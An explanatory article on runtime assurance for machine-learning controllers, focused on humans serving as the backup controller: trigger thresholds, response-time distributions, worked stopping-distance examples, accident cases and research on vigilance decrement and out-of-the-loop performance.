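# Humans as the backup controller in runtime assurance: attention, fatigue, response time and bias

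## Runtime assurance and the human as alternate controller

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a controller that nobody can fully verify. They let it run a system, monitor the system, and switch to a more dependable controller before anything becomes unsafe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call it the emerging dominant approach to safety in real autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, with uses in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots. The more dependable controller is usually simple software, but sometimes it is a person, such as a safety pilot watching an experimental aircraft, a driver in a self-driving test car, or an operator at a remote console.

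Runtime assurance addresses a problem with testing. Engineers can test a conventional aircraft at a number of points and interpolate, because its behaviour changes smoothly between them and physics predicts the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. But a very small change in the input to a machine-learning model can produce a sharply different output, and in most cases, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), no theory predicts where those jumps lie. Commercial aviation also works with failure probabilities of one in a billion flight hours, which no test-flight programme could demonstrate directly.

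### The parts and how they work together

A runtime assurance system has four main parts. The *primary controller* is the high-performing but unverified one, for instance a neural network that flies an aircraft. The *safety monitor* checks in real time whether the primary is still trustworthy. The *switch* passes on either the primary's commands or those of the *alternate controller*, which is whatever takes over when the primary no longer qualifies. The alternate may fly more slowly or abandon the mission, so long as it keeps the system safe. (Aviation standards call the primary the complex function and the alternate the recovery function; many engineers say backup controller.)

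A monitor can track the whole machine and trip when its speed, height or position leaves set bounds. It can also track the primary controller. For this, the Department of Defense suggests asking whether the present state was rare or unknown during learning, whether the input lies outside the range of the training and test data, whether the output lies outside the range that developers observed during learning, and whether a tiny change in the input at this point would greatly change the output.

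Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver or software can prevent the crash. A *recoverable state* is one from which the alternate controller can still keep the system safe. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* and maximum braking deceleration *a*, the recoverable states are those where *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. At 100 miles per hour, with hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 125 metres to stop. The monitor must order the switch while the car is still in a recoverable state, and the condition at which it does so is the *trigger threshold*.

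The set of recoverable states depends on the alternate controller as well as on the car. The formula assumes full braking from the first instant. An alternate that brakes more gently, or starts a second late, can recover from fewer states, so its trigger threshold has to be farther from the wall. People always start late, so the time available and the time needed matter a lot when the alternate is human. But moving the threshold outwards also makes the alternate interrupt the primary more often when nothing is wrong.

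The design must also specify when control returns to the primary controller. In a *latched* design, the alternate keeps control until a release condition is met, such as a human operator having assessed the problem and returned control. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the system is back within its bounds, but the two controllers may then switch back and forth repeatedly.

### From Simplex to F3269

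The architecture began as a way to introduce new control software without stopping the plant. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated their version, Simplex, on a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998). Lui Sha, a co-author of that paper, stated the general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). A high-assurance subsystem backs up a high-performance one, so that, in Crenshaw's (2008) summary, the whole system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

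Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the later steps from inside the working group that revised the aviation standard. Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory named the scheme run time assurance in 2013, and ASTM published its first standard for it, covering unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The current edition, F3269-21, is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still propose Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models, with a verified controller ready to intervene.

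The revised standard is based on an idea its drafters call coverage. Designers first define the space in which they intend the primary controller to operate, using whatever dimensions suit the case, such as speed or sensor range. For every point in that space, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and an alternate controller that can take over and keep the system safe. If either is missing, they must build one or forbid the primary controller to operate at that point.

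ASTM allows a human to serve as the primary controller or as an alternate. Using a human as an alternate fits poorly with Sha's principle, though, because a person is by far the most complex component in the system.

### What testers must verify

The Department of Defense approaches the same architecture from the tester's side. Runtime assurance can make a system much more robust, but it also adds parts that can fail and interactions between them. Testers therefore have to verify that:

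- the monitor reliably identifies, in real time, when the machine-learning model is dependable and when it is not;
- the switch to the alternate, and the switch back, are timely, effective and reliable;
- the alternate performs the mission adequately in the cases where it takes over;
- the subsystems produce no harmful emergent behaviour when they interact;
- the whole arrangement works within the intended power and cooling.

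When a person operates the alternate controller, testers must also verify that the planned concept of employment raises "no human factors issues (e.g., attention, fatigue, response time, bias)".

The sensible reading of that demand is that none of these limits may be large enough, in the planned use, to prevent a successful takeover, and testers can measure whether they are. Nobody could meet the demand literally, because everyone tires and needs some time to respond. For "bias", the relevant entry in the guidebook's glossary is "automation bias", a consistent tendency to overestimate or underestimate how dependable an automated system is. The entry for "bias" itself concerns models that favour some groups of people over others. Elsewhere in the guidebook, "automation bias" means only over-trust, and the opposite error is called "algorithm aversion". A human alternate who trusts the primary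 too much takes over too late, and one who trusts it too little takes over unnecessarily.

A *concept of employment* describes who will use a system, for what task, for how long and under what conditions. For example, an army might want to supply a remote outpost with an uncrewed cargo helicopter flown by a neural network. The concept of employment might state that one trained operator watches one helicopter from a ground station, handles three ninety-minute flights between midnight and six in the morning, and, on an alert, takes over by radio link and lands at the nearest clear site. Moving the flights to the afternoon or giving the operator four helicopters would leave the hardware and software unchanged, but it would change what the tester has to evaluate. Passing a test under the original concept would not show that the system would pass under the new one.

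Because the check applies to a planned use, testing the machine alone is not enough, and work on the human side can start early. The Department of Defense notes that testers can often assess whether a proposed concept of employment is feasible before anyone has chosen a design for the machine-learning model.

### Where people hold the role

Test programmes for autonomous aircraft rely heavily on human alternates. Nagarajan and colleagues say the prevailing practice is to use the safety pilot as a "catch-all recovery function". Their example is an experimental aircraft whose design co-author Suresh Kannan contributed to the standard. Its controller contains a neural network that learns, in flight, how the real aircraft differs from the mathematical model engineers used to design the controller. If the aircraft begins to behave badly, the safety pilot takes over.

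Another example in the standard makes the pilot a secondary backup. Mike Vukas of the Federal Aviation Administration contributed the design, a machine-learning autopilot that keeps learning in flight to improve its performance. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an automatic recovery function intervenes. The pilot backs up that function and can step in by disengaging the autopilot or taking the yoke. The pilot usually has less to do under this arrangement but may face a harder task in an emergency, because by then the autopilot has acted unsafely, the automatic recovery has failed or never triggered, and some of the safety margin has gone.

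Companies that test self-driving cars put a safety driver at the wheel, and owners of partly automated cars do much the same job. Remote operators do it through a data link, with only the pictures and instrument readings that the link carries. The roles can also be reversed. In fighter aircraft with automatic ground collision avoidance, the pilot is the primary controller and software is the alternate.

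These jobs differ in who has to notice the problem. In a *prompted takeover*, the system alerts the person or requests help, and the person then has to understand the situation and act. In an *unprompted takeover*, the person gets no alert and must notice that something is wrong, decide that it is bad enough to intervene, and then control the machine. The person is then monitor, switch and alternate controller at once, so the checks on the monitor and the switch apply to the person as well. For people who serve as runtime monitors, the Department of Defense wants testers to measure latency and the timeliness of the information the monitors receive, and it requires that monitoring stay effective under high workload, fatigue and boredom.

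Monitors miss some dangerous situations, and designers who want fewer false alarms generally have to accept more misses. If the person is the only protection left when the monitor misses a danger, a system designed for prompted takeovers still depends on unprompted ones. A safety pilot who serves as a catch-all must also handle failures for which nobody wrote a monitor. A test in which every trial begins with an alarm therefore omits unprompted takeovers.

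### Assurance for a person

Runtime assurance lets engineers use an unverified primary controller because they have verified the parts around it. Nagarajan and colleagues write that, under the draft second edition, the parts that bound the primary must have the assurance level that the primary's own function would have required. If that function needs development assurance level A, the strictest in civil aviation, the monitor, the switch and the alternate must meet level A too. The published edition ties the level to a safety assessment.

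NASA's recommendations, in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), are more detailed. Developers should verify that the fallback is correct and safe from any viable system state once the monitor has found a violation. The fallback should cover all foreseeable operating conditions and should not fail from the same causes that disable the primary. Its availability should match how safety-critical the job is.

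These requirements are hard but ordinary for a software alternate. A simple controller continuously computes a safe command, so one is ready when the system switches control. Engineers can test the controller from thousands of simulated starting states, or prove mathematically that it keeps the system within bounds. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion volume, describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy under test.

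A person does not behave deterministically and does not always have a command ready. After an hour of watching a machine that needed no help, the operator may have their hands off the controls and be thinking about something else. A person is also not always independent of the primary controller's problems. Fog that degrades a camera's image also hides the road from the driver, and a broken data link can cut off a remote operator when the vehicle most needs one. Testers cannot verify a person's response from every viable state, because they can test only a limited number of people in a limited number of situations, and each person's condition varies somewhat from day to day.

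Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance designs that work with an alternate nobody has verified. The alternate proposes a recovery path, and the primary may continue only after the system has checked by simulation that the path is safe. If the alternate later fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed the check. These designs need a recovery path before anyone has to use it, and a human alternate doesn't supply one. The system cannot simulate what a particular driver will do in the next four seconds, and it has no stored path to follow if the driver does nothing.

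There is still a case for a human backup, because designers can write monitors and recovery functions only for hazards they have thought of, while an experienced pilot may recognise and handle one that nobody listed. Authorities also use examinations, licences, medical checks and limits on working hours to assure human performance. But a licence shows that its holder could do the task on the day of the examination, and is much weaker evidence of how they would perform on the third flight of a night shift, after two uneventful hours. The Department of Defense acknowledges that people's responses to these systems vary greatly, both between individuals and over time, and names training and operator selection as remedies. It adds that some designs may produce more variation among users than others, and that testers can measure this. Two systems with the same average takeover performance could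 therefore differ a lot in their worst takeovers, which are the ones that cause accidents.

ASTM relaxes the assurance required of the primary controller when an alternate stands behind it, whereas Brat and Pai want both the alternate and full assurance of the primary, as defence in depth. Their position seems better when the alternate is a human, because the least predictable part of the system must then handle each failure of the primary. However, a primary that hardly ever fails makes it harder for the person watching to stay attentive.

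Under the coverage rule in F3269, the primary may not operate at any point where no alternate can keep the system safe. The drafters had quantities such as speed and sensor range in mind, but the same logic can apply to the hour of the night, the length of the watch or the number of vehicles per operator. If the helicopter operator cannot reliably recover the aircraft on the third flight before dawn, that flight is outside the system's coverage, and the concept of employment has to exclude it or provide another alternate.

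## Time available and time needed

A software backup controller can issue its first command a fraction of a second after the monitor trips, but a person usually needs seconds, and the delay varies from one takeover to the next. This delay is often the largest term in calculating where the trigger threshold has to be.

### Recoverable states with a slow alternate

The switch has to happen while the system can still recover, so a monitor can't check only whether the next state is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that physical systems have inertia, so by the time that check fails, it may be too late to correct anything. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes one method that looks further ahead. The monitor works out what would happen if the primary controller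 kept control for one more control interval and the safety controller then took over. If the resulting path violates a safety condition at any point, the monitor switches immediately.

When the backup is software, that interval is tiny. If the monitor repeats its check fifty times a second, a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) moves 0.6 metres between checks. When the backup is a human, the calculation has to assume that the primary stays in control until the person has taken over, by which time the car may have travelled 100 or 200 metres. Nobody knows in advance how long a particular person will take on a particular occasion.

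For a car heading straight for an obstacle, the delay adds one term to the stopping condition. If the alternate starts braking τ seconds after the trigger, the car stops in time only when

*d* ≥ *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration. The second term is the braking distance, which is the same for every alternate that brakes equally hard. The first is the distance the car covers while it waits. Each extra second of delay therefore makes another *v* metres of road unrecoverable and moves the trigger threshold outwards by the same distance.

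### What fills the time needed

The *time available* runs from the trigger condition to the last moment at which anyone or anything can still prevent harm. The *time needed* runs from the trigger condition until the human and the machine have completed the recovery. Suppose that the uncrewed cargo helicopter from the earlier example starts to drift towards a ridge. The time needed then has six parts:

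- *Alert.* The monitor registers the condition and sounds an alarm. A monitor that waits for several bad readings in a row, to avoid false alarms, uses up time here.
- *Noticing.* The operator hears the alarm or sees the light.
- *Understanding.* The operator works out that the aircraft is drifting, and towards what.
- *Deciding.* The operator chooses between climbing, stopping in a hover and turning away.
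- *Acting.* The operator reaches for the controls and gives the command.
- *Machine response.* The data link carries the command, and the aircraft changes course.

In an unprompted takeover there is no alert, and nothing limits how long noticing can take.

Nuclear engineers use nearly the same breakdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022), divides an operator's task into detection, understanding, decision-making and action, and adds coordination when several teams are involved. Each step depends on the success of the earlier ones, so an operator who misunderstands the alarm may decide and act quickly but still do the wrong thing.

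The safety requirement compares the two times. Both vary, so designers can't just subtract one average from the other. They have to show that

P(time needed > time available) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest failure probability they are prepared to accept.

Finishing in time is also not the same as finishing correctly. The NRC calculates the two risks separately. *P*ₜ is the probability that an action takes longer than the time available, assuming that people work at a normal pace without complications. *P*꜀ is the probability that they make a mistake even though they have enough time. The overall probability of failure is

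*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*꜀)(1 − *P*ₜ).

If one takeover in a hundred comes too late and five in a hundred go wrong for other reasons, the total failure rate is about 6%. Time pressure should be counted in *P*꜀ because people who feel rushed make more mistakes, so an analyst who looks only at response times would miss this effect of a short deadline.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an automated car travels at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 75 metres to stop. Its monitor detects a stationary obstacle 150 metres ahead and alerts the driver. The car can travel another 75 metres, which takes 2.5 seconds at constant speed, before braking must begin. The time needed runs from the trigger until the brakes take hold, because the deadline already allows for the distance needed to stop.

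Suppose drivers' response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a sigma of 0.5. The logarithm of the response time then follows a bell curve, so most responses are fairly close to the median but a few take much longer. If drivers have 2.5 seconds to take over, half of all takeovers come too late.

A late takeover may still reduce the impact speed. A driver who needs 3.5 seconds to take over hits the obstacle at about 19 metres per second instead of 30. But roughly one driver in twelve needs more than 5 seconds and hits it without braking.

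To cover 99% of drivers, the designer has to allow 2.5 × e^(0.5 × 2.33), or about 8 seconds, for the driver to respond. The car travels 240 metres in that time, so the alert must come about 315 metres before the obstacle. An automatic alternate with a delay of 0.2 seconds needs only 81 metres.

| Alternate | Delay allowed for | Warning distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.2 s | 81 m |
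| Human, 50% in time | 2.5 s | 150 m |
| Human, 99% in time | 8.0 s | 315 m |
| Human, 99.9% in time | 11.7 s | 427 m |

The slowest responses largely determine how much time drivers need. The mean response time in this example is 2.8 seconds, but if a designer allowed only that much, 40% of takeovers would come too late. Making drivers more consistent can help about as much as making them faster. Halving sigma from 0.5 to 0.25 with the same median would cut the distance needed for 99% coverage from 315 to about 209 metres. Halving the median instead would cut it to about 195 metres.

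Several of the assumptions are optimistic. A lognormal curve implies that everyone responds eventually. If 2% of drivers never respond, for example because they are asleep, no warning distance is long enough for 99% of drivers. The example also assumes that the car holds its speed while the driver gets ready, but the driver may be taking over because the primary controller is malfunctioning. If a fault makes the car accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the distance for an 8-second response grows from 315 to about 392 metres.

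The time available varies too. Suppose the monitor gives a median of 8 seconds with a sigma of 0.3, because it detects some obstacles earlier than others. The share of late takeovers then rises from 1% to 2.3% if the time available and the time needed are independent. Often they won't be, because conditions such as fog shorten the range at which a camera detects an obstacle and also make the obstacle harder for the driver to recognise. With a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the two times, nearly 5% of takeovers are late.

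### Measures and limits

In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah propose making this comparison a certification test. The *available operational time window* runs from the trigger condition to the hazardous event. The *time on procedure* runs from the same trigger until the operator and the machine have averted the event. It consists of detection time, reaction time and machine response time. The *probability of failure to complete* is the share of attempts in which the procedure takes longer than the window, and they regard less than 0.1% as acceptable. Manufacturers would have to list the hazards, establish the shortest, most likely and longest window for each, and show across a range of scenarios that the procedure fits inside the window with some margin.

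Subtracting the recovery time from the time available can give the wrong answer when the recovery changes the deadline. In the worked example, the car would reach the obstacle in 5 seconds at constant speed, and braking to a stop also takes 5 seconds. The driver has 2.5 seconds to start braking, not zero as subtraction would suggest, because the car approaches the obstacle more slowly as it brakes. Analysts must either include the braking in the deadline, as the example does, or simulate the whole manoeuvre.

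*Analyzing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) Using Model-Based Systems Engineering Diagrams* (Bashatah, Sherry and colleagues, 2021) uses simulation to test whether a procedure fits in the time available. It breaks the procedure into steps, gives each step a range of possible durations, and runs the procedure many times with random draws. The *procedure buffer time* for each run is the time window minus the time spent on the procedure, and a run fails if the buffer is negative. In one illustration, 23% of runs fail. The designers then have to revise the procedure or the displays and run the simulation again.

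The durations depend on how often operators perform a step and on the cue that prompts it. If the cue is conspicuous but its wording doesn't match the action, the model's most likely duration is 0.08 seconds (at most 2) for a step operators perform every day and 121 seconds (at most 350) for one they perform once a year or less. If the cue is in view, conspicuous and clearly worded, the model uses the same range, up to 1.5 seconds, however rare the step is. Some of these values are shorter than a simple human reaction, so they can only suit steps that the operator already expects. They are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how long a surprised person will take.

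A crew with minutes rather than seconds to respond can still run out of time. Bashatah and colleagues list Swissair flight 111 as a case in which the crew could not finish the procedure before the hazardous event. The aircraft crashed into the sea sixteen minutes after the pilots reported smoke in the cockpit, killing all 229 people on board. In those sixteen minutes, the crew had to look for the source of the smoke, try to remove it and decide when to divert.

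According to Sherry and Bashatah, US guidance on autopilot failures assumes a fixed human delay for each phase of flight. It allows the pilot 3 seconds to recognise a fault in climb, cruise, descent or holding, 1 second in manoeuvring flight and on approach, and no delay in the last phase of landing. They trace the 3-second figure to a 1968 circular, from a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. They also object that a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no fault. The objection applies equally to safety drivers and remote operators, and it suggests that any single fixed delay is a weak substitute for a distribution of delays.

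Estimating the distribution is hard, even in an industry with written procedures and simulators. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes an online workshop in which a small group of specialists from the NRC and the nuclear industry pooled their experience of estimating time required and time available. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) recommends making a first estimate of the time required and then adjusting it for the factors that affect performance. The NRC recognises twenty such factors, including mental fatigue, distraction and unfamiliarity with the situation. An analyst who measured a distribution on rested operators in the afternoon would need to make this kind of adjustment before applying it to a night shift.

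Procedures often lack the information needed for the calculation. Bashatah (2024), in *A Method for Formal Analysis and Simulation of Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)*, observes that authorities certify the machine and license the operator but regulate the procedures only loosely. When she and Sherry used a language model to turn a vehicle's user manual into steps, the steps lacked the trigger, the point at which the driver has to "take over immediately". Both the time available and the time needed are measured from that trigger, so neither can be calculated without it.

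### Accidents that left no time

Sherry and Bashatah also applied their measures to 48 vehicle accidents. Thirteen had no usable data, in some cases because the operator never intervened. Of the remaining 35, ten were rear-end collisions. In three of those, the operator braked, but harder braking would have prevented the crash. In the other seven, avoiding the collision would have required a deceleration of more than 0.7 g, which is close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. The vehicles in these seven were going too fast, and the hazards appeared too late, for any intervention to succeed.

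In those seven cases, the vehicle was already outside its recoverable states when the hazard appeared. A more alert driver might have reduced the impact speed but could not have prevented the crash. Only a lower travelling speed or earlier detection could have prevented it.

Seven out of ten is a poor estimate of how often this happens, because the sample is small and contains only accidents, not takeovers that worked. It also leaves out operators who never reacted, which removes some of the worst human failures. The automation was also sometimes very limited. In one rear-end crash on a motorway slip road, the only automatic function Sherry and Bashatah list as active is a forward collision warning. The study shows that a human backup can have no chance, but it cannot establish how common that is when an automated system is driving.

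*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The automated driving system detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, but it never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, so most of the time between detection and impact had passed before she could respond.

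At the braking rate from the worked example, the car needed about 34 metres to stop, so braking had to begin roughly 1.7 seconds before the car reached the pedestrian. That left nearly 4 seconds between the first detection and the deadline for braking, but the operator looked up after that deadline. The trigger also came too late, because by the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system was designed to handle. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the operator instead. The software had information while the car could still stop, but it had no threshold for turning that information into an alert.

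### What an earlier trigger costs

Warning people sooner gives them more time to respond, but the warning then comes before the primary has had a chance to deal with the situation. Suppose the automated car approaches 1,000 stationary vehicles and handles 999 of them without help, normally starting to brake 200 metres away. A monitor that alerts the driver at 315 metres gives 999 needless alerts and one necessary one. A monitor that triggers an automatic brake at the last safe moment intervenes only once. Even if the two monitors have identical sensors and software, the first produces more false alarms, only because it has to leave time for a slower alternate, the driver.

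In automatic ground collision avoidance for fighter aircraft, the automation backs up the pilot. Its designers measured the time available back from the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an attentive pilot would have acted by then. A backup this fast can wait until the primary controller has plainly failed, but a human backup has to start while it is still uncertain whether anything is wrong. Starting that early leads to false alarms, which erode people's confidence in the system.

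Sometimes an earlier trigger isn't possible because the sensors don't reach far enough. If the car's monitor can detect obstacles only within 150 metres, designers can achieve 99% coverage with human drivers only by limiting the car to about 16 metres per second (58 km/h). With the 0.2-second automatic alternate, the car could travel at about 41 metres per second using the same sensor. Under the coverage rule in the aviation standard, the human's delay therefore removes the speeds between those two from the primary's permitted range.

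Designers can also have the machine extend the time available. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a fast-moving swarm of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in non-intersecting circles until a human intervenes. This gives the human minutes instead of seconds to respond. But the first recovery is automatic, so the human is no longer the only backup.

### Why a better primary may not help in proportion

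The rate of harm from failed takeovers is a product:

rate of harm = rate of triggers × probability that the takeover fails

Here "triggers" means situations that really need a takeover, including any that the monitor misses. A single limit on failed takeovers, such as 0.1% of triggers, can't suit every system because the failure rate it allows depends on how often triggers occur. It allows one failed takeover per thousand hours if triggers occur once an hour, but one per million hours if they occur once every thousand hours.

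A primary controller that fails a hundred times less often makes the system a hundred times safer only if the human's failure rate stays the same. Suppose the original primary needs help once every 100 hours and the human fails 1% of the time, which gives one failed takeover per 10,000 hours. The improved primary needs help once every 10,000 hours, but its operator has become inattentive and out of practice and fails 20% of the time. That gives one failed takeover per 50,000 hours, a fivefold improvement. A more modest upgrade could even make the system less safe. If the primary needed help ten times less often but the human's failure rate rose from 1% to 15%, failed takeovers would become 50% more frequent.

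Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic reasons to expect the time needed to rise. An operator who takes over an industrial process needs manual skill to stabilise it and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. She cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly and with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time even when the operator's skill is intact.

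The remaining triggers may also be harder to handle. Engineers tend to fix common and well-understood failures first, which leaves the human with the rare and strange ones. Bainbridge wrote that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder.

None of this determines the size of the effect, and Bainbridge's argument doesn't imply that improving the primary controller usually increases harm. If the human already fails in 30% of takeovers, a tenfold drop in triggers must reduce harm, because the failure rate can rise only to 100%, less than four times its current level. The danger is greatest where people currently perform very well and the improvement in the primary controller is moderate. The model by Bashatah and colleagues gives some reason to think that a clear, well-worded alert can keep the response to a rare event quick, though it can't restore lost manual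 skill. An alert helps only when the monitor has detected the problem. Without an alert, the time needed to take over depends on whether the person was still watching.

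## Attention while the automation is in control

A person who backs up a dependable machine spends nearly all their time watching it work. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully watch a screen for submarines. Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour it made a double step, which the watcher had to report. In his results, published in 1948, watchers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

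The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), urging people to be especially attentive did not prevent it. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline.

### What changes during a watch

A watcher might report fewer signals because signals have become harder to tell from the background, or because the watcher now wants more evidence before speaking up. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, measures how well someone tells signals from non-signals. The *criterion*, *c*, measures how reluctant they are to report one. If *H* is the share of signals they report, *F* the share of non-signals they wrongly report, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations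 on a bell curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The watcher may also simply stop paying attention for a while and report nothing. In this invented example, a watcher starts by catching 84% of signals, and each kind of change lowers that figure to below 70%.

| State of the watcher | Signals reported | False reports | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
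| Sensitivity has halved | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Criterion is stricter | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Attention is absent a fifth of the time | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 |

The last row explains much of the long dispute over the decrement. Someone who discriminates well but is not paying attention for a fifth of the watch scores like someone with poorer sensitivity and a stricter criterion on these two measures. Klein and Feltmate warn that the standard analysis can hardly distinguish the two cases.

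The best-known estimate of the decline comes from a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate still rely on. It covers 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, by an average of 0.71 standardised units. These units exclude stable differences between people, so the figure looks larger than one from an ordinary comparison between two groups. A review of experiments from the 1970s found that sensitivity fell by about 20% where it fell reliably.

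*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a decline in sensitivity during a task of only 18 minutes. The average drop was 1.09 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 86% of people got worse. Among people who received periodic feedback, the average drop was 0.40 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 66% getting worse.

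To separate the three explanations, researchers vary the signal's strength and plot the share of signals people report at each strength. Poorer sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and a stricter criterion shifts it sideways. Lapses lower its maximum, because people who aren't paying attention miss even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence for all three changes.

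Later work mostly confirms that people lapse more often and adopt a stricter criterion for responding as a task goes on. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, 129 people did an online task in which they judged whether the gap between two marks exceeded a set value. Between the first and last four minutes, the evidence was decisive for more lapses, strong for a stricter criterion and only anecdotal for poorer sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different task, found a similar pattern. Whether sensitivity also declines is still disputed, even within one laboratory. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) found both a loss of sensitivity and a criterion shift in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*. Skinner,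 Cook and colleagues (2026) found only the shift in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

### Why it happens

The most popular theory of why vigilance declines holds that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it. This fits the finding that rest helps, but rival theories fit it too. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory qualitative and vague. The theory also has difficulty explaining why feedback helps, since someone whose attention had run out should not recover much on learning their score.

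Another theory is that attention shifts away from the task. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis of individual participants' data, found that people's minds wander more often the longer they work on a task. It also cites estimates that people's minds wander for 30% to 50% of their waking moments. Mind-wandering would produce the lapses that the curve-fitting studies found. People who are more motivated and more interested in a task also show less mind-wandering and steadier responses over time, which is hard to explain if the supply of attention is fixed. Both theories could be true, though, since a tiring task might make the mind more likely to wander.

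The stricter criterion may be a reasonable response to rare signals. A watcher who wants to minimise the expected cost should report a signal only when the evidence favours it by more than

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false report)/(cost of a miss)

where *p* is the probability that any given event is a signal. If engineers make a primary controller ten times more reliable, *p* falls roughly tenfold and the evidence required rises tenfold. An operator who has learned this from experience will wait longer before deciding that an odd movement means trouble. The formula also allows for the cost of a miss, so an operator who fully took in that a miss could kill someone would keep a low threshold. Experience teaches how rare failures are much more effectively than it teaches how bad they are.

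Lapses and a stricter criterion for intervening cause different failures in a human backup controller. An operator with a stricter criterion may let a gradual drift go on too long but will still react to a pedestrian in the road, while an operator whose attention has lapsed may miss both.

Real supervision is harder than laboratory tasks in some ways and easier in others. Mackworth's watchers had 24 signals an hour, while a safety driver may wait weeks for a real emergency. But the driver has a changing scene to look at, and a road hazard is usually bigger and lasts longer than a double step of a pointer. The laboratory percentages therefore don't apply to real supervision, but the decline still seems to start within half an hour, even when people intend to stay attentive.

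### Out of the loop

Someone can stay awake and attentive and still not know what the machine is doing. The usual name for this knowledge is *situation awareness*. The engineer Mica Endsley defines it as having three levels: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. Drivers who brake for themselves know how hard the car is braking because their own foot is doing it, but when they watch a computer brake, they have to work that out and may not bother. Engineers call such a person *out of the loop*.

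Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, whose role ranged from offering advice to making every decision. When the system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions on their own. They had perceived the relevant facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

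If the loss occurs after perception, making an operator look at the right display won't be enough. The study's task involved choosing routes, however, so the extra decision time is weak evidence of how many seconds a driver would lose in an emergency.

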